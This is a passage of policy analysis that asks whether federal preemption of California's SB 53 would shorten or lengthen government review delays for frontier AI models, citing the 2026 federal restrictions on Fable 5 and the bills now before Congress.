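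But the same statute could impose a federal waiting period that developers would not otherwise face. If that wait were 30 days, a 35 percent chance of it would cancel the expected time saved. At 50 percent, preemption would delay each model by an expected 4.6 days. These probabilities are guesses, and a federal review that ran alongside a company's own tests would cause less delay.

The events of 2026 support the argument that federal rules may be stricter than state ones. The federal government imposed both of the known government delays, of 13 and 19 days, so preempting SB 53 would not have shortened either company's delay. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in an evening with powers it already had, while California's proposals still have to pass the legislature. One bill now before Congress would go further and require approval for every covered model.

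Supporters of preemption can answer that a federal statute could also make federal reviews faster and more predictable. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A deadline for officials' decisions could have shortened Fable 5's 19 days offline, though Congress could set one without preempting SB 53.

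A moratorium with no federal duties would avoid this trade-off, but it has the least support in Congress of any version of preemption. If a divided Congress passes no frontier AI bill in 2027, developers will still face both the state paperwork and a federal review process that most of them can't read.
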